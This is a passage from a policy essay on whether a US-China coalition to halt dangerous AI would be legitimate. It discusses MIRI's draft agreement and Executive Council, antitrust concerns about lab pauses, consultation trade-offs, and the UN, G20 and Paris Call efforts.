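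The objection is much weaker if China can regain access to chips by showing restraint. The United States could offer a set number of guaranteed chips for every large data centre that China opened to inspectors, and stop deliveries if the inspections stopped. China would gain from each step, while the United States would risk only the chips it had already delivered. The United States was making no such offer in late 2026, and one would be hard to make while it was selling China some advanced chips without asking for restraint in return.

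## May so small a group decide for everyone?

In the two-power example, a coalition of the United States and China is profitable if both countries gain. The calculation excludes the roughly four-fifths of the world's people who live elsewhere, although a halt could delay medicines they need or leave them dependent on whoever holds the technology afterwards.

The rest of the world gains 6.8 in the example when the two powers hold back, because it bears none of the costs. But if it lost 8 from slower progress in medicine and the economy, it would end up 1.2 worse off, while the two powers still gained 3.9 each. They could make up that loss from their combined gain of 7.8, but the definition of k doesn't require them to. If the rest of the world lost more than 14.6 from the delay, the halt would leave the world as a whole worse off and still be profitable for both powers.

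The rest of the world could also lose if the two powers later resumed development together and kept everyone else out. It would then be like a country that had lost the race. In the example, it would lose 6 × 0.85 = 5.1, leaving 1.7 of its original gain. If the race loss were 12 instead of 6, the rest of the world would end up 3.4 worse off than if nobody had held back.

### Who should have a say?

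A common democratic principle is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda, notes that this might require participation, deliberation and political equality. It also cites the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, who argue that global AI governance is democratically legitimate only if the public can influence how decisions are made. A private deal between Washington and Beijing would fail that test because almost no one could influence it.

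Leaders outside the two powers have made similar demands. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

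A say in decisions about AI is of little use to a government that lacks information about its development. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that AI development is becoming more secretive, which will make it harder for other governments, including American allies, to tell how close the leaders are to AGI. The essay quotes Bostrom's description of people who think such decisions are too important to leave to "a bunch of AI programmers, tech CEOs, or government insiders".

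Outsiders have a much stronger claim to a say in some of a coalition's actions than in others. If the United States and China stop building dangerous AI, they affect other countries without giving them orders. If they then cut off a third country's supply of chips or threaten its data centres, they are governing that country, and its people can reasonably ask who gave the coalition that authority.

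Building AI, like stopping it, affects everyone without their consent. Requiring everyone's agreement to stop, but nobody's to continue, would favour the builders. It would also let the least worried government decide, as in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's example of a treaty that needs every signature.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a less demanding standard in 2006. Under it, a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, follow its own rules, and do better than any feasible alternative. A two-power coalition might meet the last condition at first, because no broader body could stop dangerous AI in time. Its claim to meet that condition would be weaker if it later prevented a broader body from developing.

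### A treaty with two classes of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Critics argue that the treaty made an existing inequality permanent in law. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after India had tested bombs of its own. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

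MIRI modelled much of its draft AI agreement on the nuclear treaty. The draft is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would give up superintelligence along with everyone else. But they would keep the lead they had when the halt began, because people could go on using existing models. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the computing power allowed for new ones, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Most of those models are American or Chinese, and an Indian company would not be allowed to train a rival to any of them. It could adapt an open-weight model, using at most 10^23 operations.

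That is hard to reconcile with Mottley's wish for every country to build AI on its own terms. In return, the two powers could pay for shared regional pools of chips, which participants at the Barbados summit proposed as a way to give countries a basic level of computing power. At MIRI's 2025 price, a pool of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, a trivial sum for a superpower. But at the speed assumed earlier, it could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under 12 days, so it would need inspectors.

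The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that it is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built bombs, and North Korea signed but later left. Resentment of the treaty was only part of the reason. India had lost a border war to China, which then tested a bomb, so a fairer treaty might not have changed India's mind. A halt on superintelligence might fail if even one country refused to join or left.

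### Safety pact or cartel?

The labs have their own legitimacy problem, because an agreement to slow down would also protect them from competition. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that this protection is the agreement's purpose. Customers can switch chatbots very easily, so each company must keep paying for better models just to keep its customers. A pact would end this race, but it would be illegal, and Chinese open-weight models, which Doctorow puts only four months behind, would catch up. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence gives the government a reason to permit the pact and ban the Chinese models.

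Others share the suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics told NPR that a slowdown could entrench the frontier labs just as many other companies were trying to catch up. The investor Ben Horowitz discusses the dangers of a few labs dominating AI in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), but he is arguing against restrictions on open models and doesn't describe a slowdown as a cartel.

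In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause. The subscribers' objection would remain even if Congress changed the law.

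The coverage formula shows why this concern is hard to dismiss. Suppose a lab sees no danger in AI, so v is zero, but expects a pact to raise its profits by 3 through higher prices and lower spending. That turns its fixed cost of 2 into a gain of 1. If the pact has coverage of 0.85, the lab loses 0.9 to outsiders and comes out 0.1 ahead. A group of such labs would be a profitable coalition at their customers' expense, even if their restraint made nobody safer.

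However, the danger could be real even if the labs' motives are bad. If it is, higher profits could persuade labs to hold back when concern for safety would not. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* treats the accusation that incumbents are "raising the drawbridge" as unproven. OpenAI and Anthropic also each paused some work in autumn 2026 without an agreement, which a company interested only in a cartel had little reason to do. But both pauses were short, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, so the pauses don't settle what motivates the labs.

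The terms of an agreement would be better evidence than the companies' motives. A safety pact needs to limit only dangerous training. It can leave labs free to compete on price and products built with existing models, exempt small companies far from the frontier, and give outside inspectors access. If the labs instead asked for a ban on all foreign open-weight models, however weak, Doctorow's explanation would look much more convincing.

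### Too much power in too few hands

A body that could stop dangerous AI everywhere would be powerful. MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse several parts of its plan, including central AI facilities, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. It estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it wants to restrict. A government with the power to question these people about their work could also use that power against critics.

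MIRI replies that the present course is worse. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. An agreement would at least give governments time to set up better institutions. Governments could also limit abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly and sharing control among several countries.

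This comparison works only if someone could control a superintelligence. MIRI expects that nobody could with present methods, so the main danger is extinction, which would soon end the ten people's rule. The reply is therefore aimed mostly at people more optimistic than MIRI about control. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has good reason to reject the reply, since inspectors would gain their powers now and the benefit would come much later, if at all.

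Whoever controls the chips during a halt will be in the best position to build superintelligence when it ends. MIRI suggests ending the halt only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods work, and a globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously. It adds that leaders might also require progress on preventing concentrations of power. Of these conditions, this last one matters most to outsiders, because without it the halt could end with two countries sharing a monopoly.

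### MIRI's Executive Council

MIRI's *Summary* describes the Executive Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Each could veto any proactive decision, because these decisions require consensus. The council would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections, and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement from day to day. It could invite other countries of its choice to its discussions.

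Other signatories would have the right to request surprise inspections, help staff the division that decides which research to restrict, and take part in a review conference every three years. They wouldn't have to contribute to the regular budget, which the council's members would fund.

In return, they would accept a great deal of outside control. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. A university in Kenya that wanted to train a medium-sized language model could have to wait for the United States and China to agree.

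Countries would have little choice about joining, because the coalition would deny outsiders chips and could, as a last resort, attack their AI projects. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate. But if reviews also required consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. A signatory could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence.

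Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing regards it as part of China and would almost certainly refuse to let it join as a state. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement's council would then regulate Taiwan's most important industry, though Taiwan would have no seat on it and China would have a veto.

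No agreement can work without the two powers, which is a good argument for giving each a veto. MIRI's wish for quick decisions is a weaker argument for a small council, because the draft already lets the head of the Coalition Technical Body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. A larger council could use those thirty days to decide whether to keep the change.

The draft says that the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is also broader than the proposed council, with 35 members from every region, and can make most decisions by majority vote. An AI council could likewise reserve seats for countries elected by other signatories. Giving every new member a veto would make the limits harder to tighten, but the elected members could review uses of force without having a veto. Under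 MIRI's proposal, countries would instead negotiate for seats according to their bargaining power. This would favour the Netherlands, with its lithography machines, over Nigeria, with more than ten times as many people.

### What consultation costs and what it saves

Legitimacy also affects whether a coalition is profitable. A country that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to report smugglers, share intelligence or turn away engineers who want to keep building. In laboratory bargaining games, people often refuse an unfair share of money even though refusing leaves them with nothing. Voters may react the same way to unfair rules, even if their governments are less easily offended.

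If resentment doubles leakage from 20% to 40%, the gain to each power in the two-power example falls from 3.9 to 2.2. They could avoid this by consulting other countries first, but AI development would continue while they talked. If a fifth of the danger had passed or struck by the time they reached an agreement, each would gain 2.5, so consultation would still be worthwhile. If three-tenths had passed or struck, each would gain only 1.9, and acting at once would have been better.

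In general, consultation pays if the share of the danger that falls within the talks is less than

(l₁ − l₀) / (1 − l₀)

where l₁ is leakage without consultation and l₀ is leakage with it. The table assumes that consultation keeps leakage at 20%. The last column assumes that the danger is spread evenly over two years.

| Leakage without consultation | Share of the danger the powers can afford to let pass | Time for talks |
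|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 3 months |
| 40% | 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 37.5% | 9 months |
| 60% | 50% | 12 months |

Nobody has measured how much leakage would result from resentment, so the table cannot show how long the two powers should wait. It does suggest that they should consult early. If most of the danger comes near the end, as in Gan's scenario, six months of talks at the start would add much less risk than six months of talks later.

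UN talks can take far longer than any of these periods. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be binding and gave experts another two years to draft a text. MIRI expects the two powers' lead to last about two years.

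The two powers could instead halt first and consult during the halt. A short, fixed term would reassure outsiders that the emergency rules would not become permanent, especially if renewal required wider approval. But requiring approval would let other countries end the halt by withholding it. The two powers could reduce that risk by letting a broad vote change how they enforced the halt on others, while deciding for themselves whether to continue their own halt.

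### The UN call, the Manchester Compact and the Paris Call

At the summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres called on UN member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that a first step could be to agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines.

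Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may not bind its own companies first.

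Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

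None of these efforts could supply restraint without the largest developers. In the two-power example, if the whole world except the United States and China held back, coverage would be 0.15. Members would gain 1.2 from the lower risk and lose 7.1 to fixed costs and the race. The Paris Call includes two of the three leading labs, but even if both agreed to stop, Google could overtake them within months.

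They could supply other kinds of safety, though, because these depend less on everyone taking part.

| Effort | What it could supply without the largest developers | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| UN framework | Shared evidence and common testing methods | Access to the most advanced unreleased models |
| Manchester Compact | Safety conditions for selling AI in members' markets | Control over models that labs use only internally |
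| Paris Call | Incident alerts and tests from the companies that signed | Alerts and tests from Google, Meta and Chinese labs |

The UN may be most useful for providing evidence. It has set up an independent scientific panel so that all countries can work from the same findings, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every country has a voice. A convincing assessment of the danger would help everyone, whoever paid for it, and might bring the two powers' estimates closer together. But the panel would have trouble assessing the newest systems if the labs refused to let it test them.

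Market access may give the Manchester Compact more force. The European Union, India, Japan and Brazil are all G20 members, and American labs want customers in all of them. If these members required outside tests before a model went on sale, the labs would have a commercial reason to comply even if the United States stayed out. But the United States is also a G20 member, and the group usually works by consensus. A text that satisfied the United States might contain only general principles, so the members that wanted binding tests might have to agree on them separately.

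The Paris Call can begin sooner because its members have already signed. An alert from OpenAI about an escaped model would help other companies even if Google never sent one. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for its most dangerous model, the one outsiders most need to test.

These broader groups could also make a two-power halt more acceptable. Scientists from the UN panel could judge whether researchers had met the conditions for ending the halt, and inspectors from countries with no frontier labs could check that both powers were complying. Washington and Beijing would still have to let these inspectors in, but they might prefer them to each other's, since a country without a frontier lab has less use for what its inspectors see.
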